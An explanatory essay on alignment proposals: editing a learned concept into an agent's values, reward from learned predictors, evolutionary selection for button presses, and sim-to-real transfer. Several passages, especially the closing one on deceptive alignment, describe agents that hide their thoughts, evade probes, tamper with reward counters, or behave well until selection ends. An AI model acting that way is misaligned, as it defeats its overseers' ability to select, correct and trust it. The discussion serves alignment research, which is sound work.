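In Byrnes's plan, the agent first learns about the world. The designers then find the part of its network that represents human flourishing and give that concept a very high value, without using reward or imitation. To find it, they might have the agent watch videos and record which parts of the network become active when somebody says "human flourishing". Byrnes compares the result to a person who hears their greatest hero say that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes enthusiastic about the moon, and any plan that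 involves it now seems better to them.

In the workshop, the designers would look for the concept of a press instead. Byrnes suggests, as a simple model, that the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose the designers give "the button goes down" a value of 1 and everything else 0. If that concept makes up 0.6 of the thought of having the button pressed and 0.3 of the thought of playing a recording, then:

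```
value of having the button pressed  =  0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0  =  0.6
value of playing a recording        =  0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0  =  0.3
```

The agent prefers a press, but it also likes recordings somewhat, much as Byrnes expects a moon enthusiast to collect moon-themed trading cards. It doesn't value the current in the wire unless thinking of the current brings the press to mind. Editing is therefore better than reward learning at keeping the agent from valuing the wire, because the designers choose the target directly, and it doesn't matter that the current always comes before reward.

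Programmers could still choose the wrong part of the network. The part that becomes active during a video of a press might represent a press, a video of a press, or a hand touching a wall. Byrnes acknowledges this and would check the chosen part by studying when it is active and what it connects to. He adds that the agent must come to regard the world as real and videos as not real, which might require training it in a robot body.

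Some targets would be hard to find. Designers can look for the agent's concept of human flourishing while it watches other people, but to find its concept of "I am being sincerely helpful", they would have to examine it while it was being sincere. They could not identify such a moment from its actions, because an agent with bad motives might act the same way. The button press is easier to find because the agent can see other people press buttons.

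The designers also have to time the edit carefully. The agent must understand buttons before they can find the concept, but it must not yet be able to hide its thoughts or resist the edit. After the edit, the agent still has to value useful steps such as recharging its battery, and those steps could become goals in their own right. If the agent kept learning by the delta rule and its presses brought no reward, a learning rate of 0.2 would cut the value of a press from 1 to 0.11 after ten presses. The designers would therefore have to stop this learning or supply a reward that agreed with the edit, and a reward from the old button would bring back the problem of the wire.

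Byrnes called the plan mediocre because he could not say whether it would lead to a good future. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still lists it as an example of one of his two general types of plan. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* is more positive about the plan, naming it as one of two that stand out for being specific and practical.

### Rewarding what the agent thinks

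Byrnes's account of admiration relied on a non-behaviorist reward function, which responds to what a person is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he uses the example of a spider to explain how such a reward could arise. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, which can trigger an unpleasant reaction, but they cannot build one for having good reason to believe a spider is behind the sofa.

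The value function might extend the dislike to unseen spiders for a while, because the two situations are similar. But if nothing unpleasant happened when the spider was out of sight, the person would learn that closing their eyes solved the problem. Byrnes therefore proposes a learned predictor between the person's thoughts and the reward. It learns from visible spiders, but it also responds to the thought of a hidden one by producing a real negative reward, so the dislike lasts.

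He thinks compassion works in a similar way. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens he could never see or hear from. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. The predictor behind that feeling learns only when people are physically present, so a lifetime of getting away with small harms to absent people doesn't weaken the feeling.

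Designers could try the same arrangement with an artificial agent. They would train a predictor on the agent's internal activity during button presses they had checked in person, and during recordings and short circuits they had labelled as fakes. Then they would freeze the predictor and let it supply the reward in place of the old wire. The agent would get reward if it believed somebody had pressed the button, even with its camera covered, but it would get none for shorting the old wire, because it would know that nobody had pressed anything.

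The arrangement would also let the agent earn reward by thinking. Byrnes believes that people do this constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, by imagining how they look to people they admire, though he describes the imagined approval as a faint echo of the real thing. But even faint rewards may be enough for an agent that adds them up. If imagining a press brought a twentieth of the reward of a real one, 21 imagined presses would earn more than one real press. The predictor would have to distinguish believing in a press from picturing one, and keep doing so while the agent's reward depended on the predictor's output. That kind of pressure teaches networks to evade probes.

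Nobody has written such a reward function for a capable agent. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* asked whether researchers could find one by searching in simulation, perhaps with several agents that had to cooperate. Byrnes thinks they first need a theory that identifies a family of reward functions that includes some good ones. A search could then set the adjustable parts, such as the strength of each drive, which he would not know how to guess. In the thirst experiment, the search found that the best penalty was 0.04, which nobody would have guessed. But it could only choose among rewards for hunger and thirst, so it could not have found one for honesty.

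### Survival needs no sensor

The commenter's comparison with evolution has a weak point. An animal that starves leaves no more descendants whether or not anything records its death, so there is no record to fake. But designers who want to select for presses in real workshops must find out how many presses each agent produced, perhaps with a counter on the button. An agent that spun the counter would then have as many descendants as one that earned the presses. Selection was supposed to make agents value the press rather than its image, but it could favor either.

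*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer process based on hard facts, such as death or bankruptcy, and a fast inner one that may be misguided. The outer process is hard to fool but provides very little information. A company that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would have a single yes or no with which to judge millions or billions of decisions. The essay argues that selection can still work with so little information, but only by trying many companies at enormous cost.

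Designers might try to use death in the same way. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it while they hunt for food. Each agent's chances of dying or having young depend on its age and energy rather than on a ranking, and reward functions that help the population grow become more common. This is closer to natural selection than a central score is, but it works because the goal is survival. The commenter likewise said that evolution has one goal, procreation, and is hard to adapt to any other.

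The designers might try to make survival depend on presses. Suppose each press sends a burst of power to the agent's computer, and an agent without power dies. Selection then needs no device to count presses, but an agent that gets power another way lives just as long. A selection process without sensors favours whatever survival actually depends on, which here is power, whether or not it comes from presses.

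Selection by an outer process has one practical advantage over the agent's own reward. The reward function must grade every job as it happens, perhaps 5,000 times in an agent's life, while selection needs only one verdict at the end. The designers can spend a week on that verdict, interviewing the people involved and opening the wall to look for a repaired wire. They would catch more fakes with this better evidence, though a careful enough agent could still fake a job without leaving any trace.

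A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed that the agent should treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, the way a perception is evidence about an object. An agent unsure whether its reward was accurate would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. But it would still need some idea of what the reward was evidence of, which could be either the press or the current.

### Out of the simulator

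The simulated workshop seems to avoid this regress. The designers read the button press directly from the simulator's own variable, without a camera. Unless the agent finds a bug in the simulator or breaks out of it, it can change that variable only by getting the button pressed, so it can't produce a false count.

This works because a press is simple enough to write down as a variable. A simulator's true state contains only what its designers put there, so it includes no fact about whether a simulated person is doing well unless somebody writes a rule for which states count. The agent cannot change a mistake in that rule, but the mistake still shapes what selection favours.

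The agent must also move from the simulator, where "the button goes down" meant that a certain number changed, to the workshop, where it means that a piece of plastic moves. The agent might carry its concern over to the plastic. Or it might learn that its early world was a simulation and still want the number to change, in which case it would prefer a copy of the simulator to a button. Either desire would have produced the same count during selection.

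Byrnes considers this change of surroundings a terrifyingly hard problem. His example is an AI that learns compassion in simulation and then feels it for other AIs but not for people. The agent's real reward channel is a further difficulty. Selection may have removed every agent that shorted a simulated wire, but the agent could never reach the chips and cables it actually runs on, so *f* was zero for that hardware.

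Published experiments offer some hope that what a search finds can transfer to new settings. The rule from Oh and colleagues worked in games with very different observations and actions, and *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) describes learning a reward function using detailed rewards, then testing it where the task gave only sparse ones. But the new settings still had a task score that the agents could not tamper with, so these tests measured skill and did not show whether an agent would prefer a real event to a fake one.

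*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the related question of how a discovered rule performs when the agent's partner is also adapting. In a single-player game, the environment and the reward function do not change in response to what the agent learns, but a teammate does. The person at the button may also change, growing careless when the agent does well and suspicious when it does badly. Agents selected alongside a simulated person who never changed would have had no experience of this.

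### Selected for presses, wanting something else

Even a perfect count in a perfect copy of the workshop would select agents for what they do, not for what they value. In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discuss what happens when a search over possible systems finds one that itself plans towards a goal. They call this system a mesa-optimizer and point out that its goal may differ from the one the search used to judge it. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. It scores well as long as the way to get dust is to clean the floor, but in a room with a potted plant it could tip out the soil and vacuum that up instead.

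The thirst experiment is a small example of this. The search counted only food, but its best agents also had a drive to drink. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who say organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". People who use contraception fit this description.

The commenter could accept all of this, because the proposal only needs evolution to have given people a concern for some real things, and either food or water would qualify. But designers want a particular concern, and many others would earn the same count. In the simulator, an agent that wanted presses would have as many descendants as one that wanted a pleased person, or one that feared opening walls and liked red buttons. The designers could add situations that separated these wants, as they added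 wires, but each new situation would remove only the rivals that behave differently in it.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a rival, deceptive alignment, that no such situation would remove. Suppose an agent wants the current, understands that designers are selecting agents by their presses, and expects the selection to end. If it cares about what happens after that, its best plan is to leave every wire alone until then. It earns as many presses as an agent that wants them, whatever *f* is, so putting more wires in the simulator removes only the agents too impatient or too ignorant to wait.

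The designers could try to finish selecting before any agent could reason like this. An agent that simple might not yet have a concept of a press that would still work in a real workshop, and its wants could change again as it learned more. If the designers waited for the concept to form, they would be selecting among agents that might also understand the purpose of the selection.
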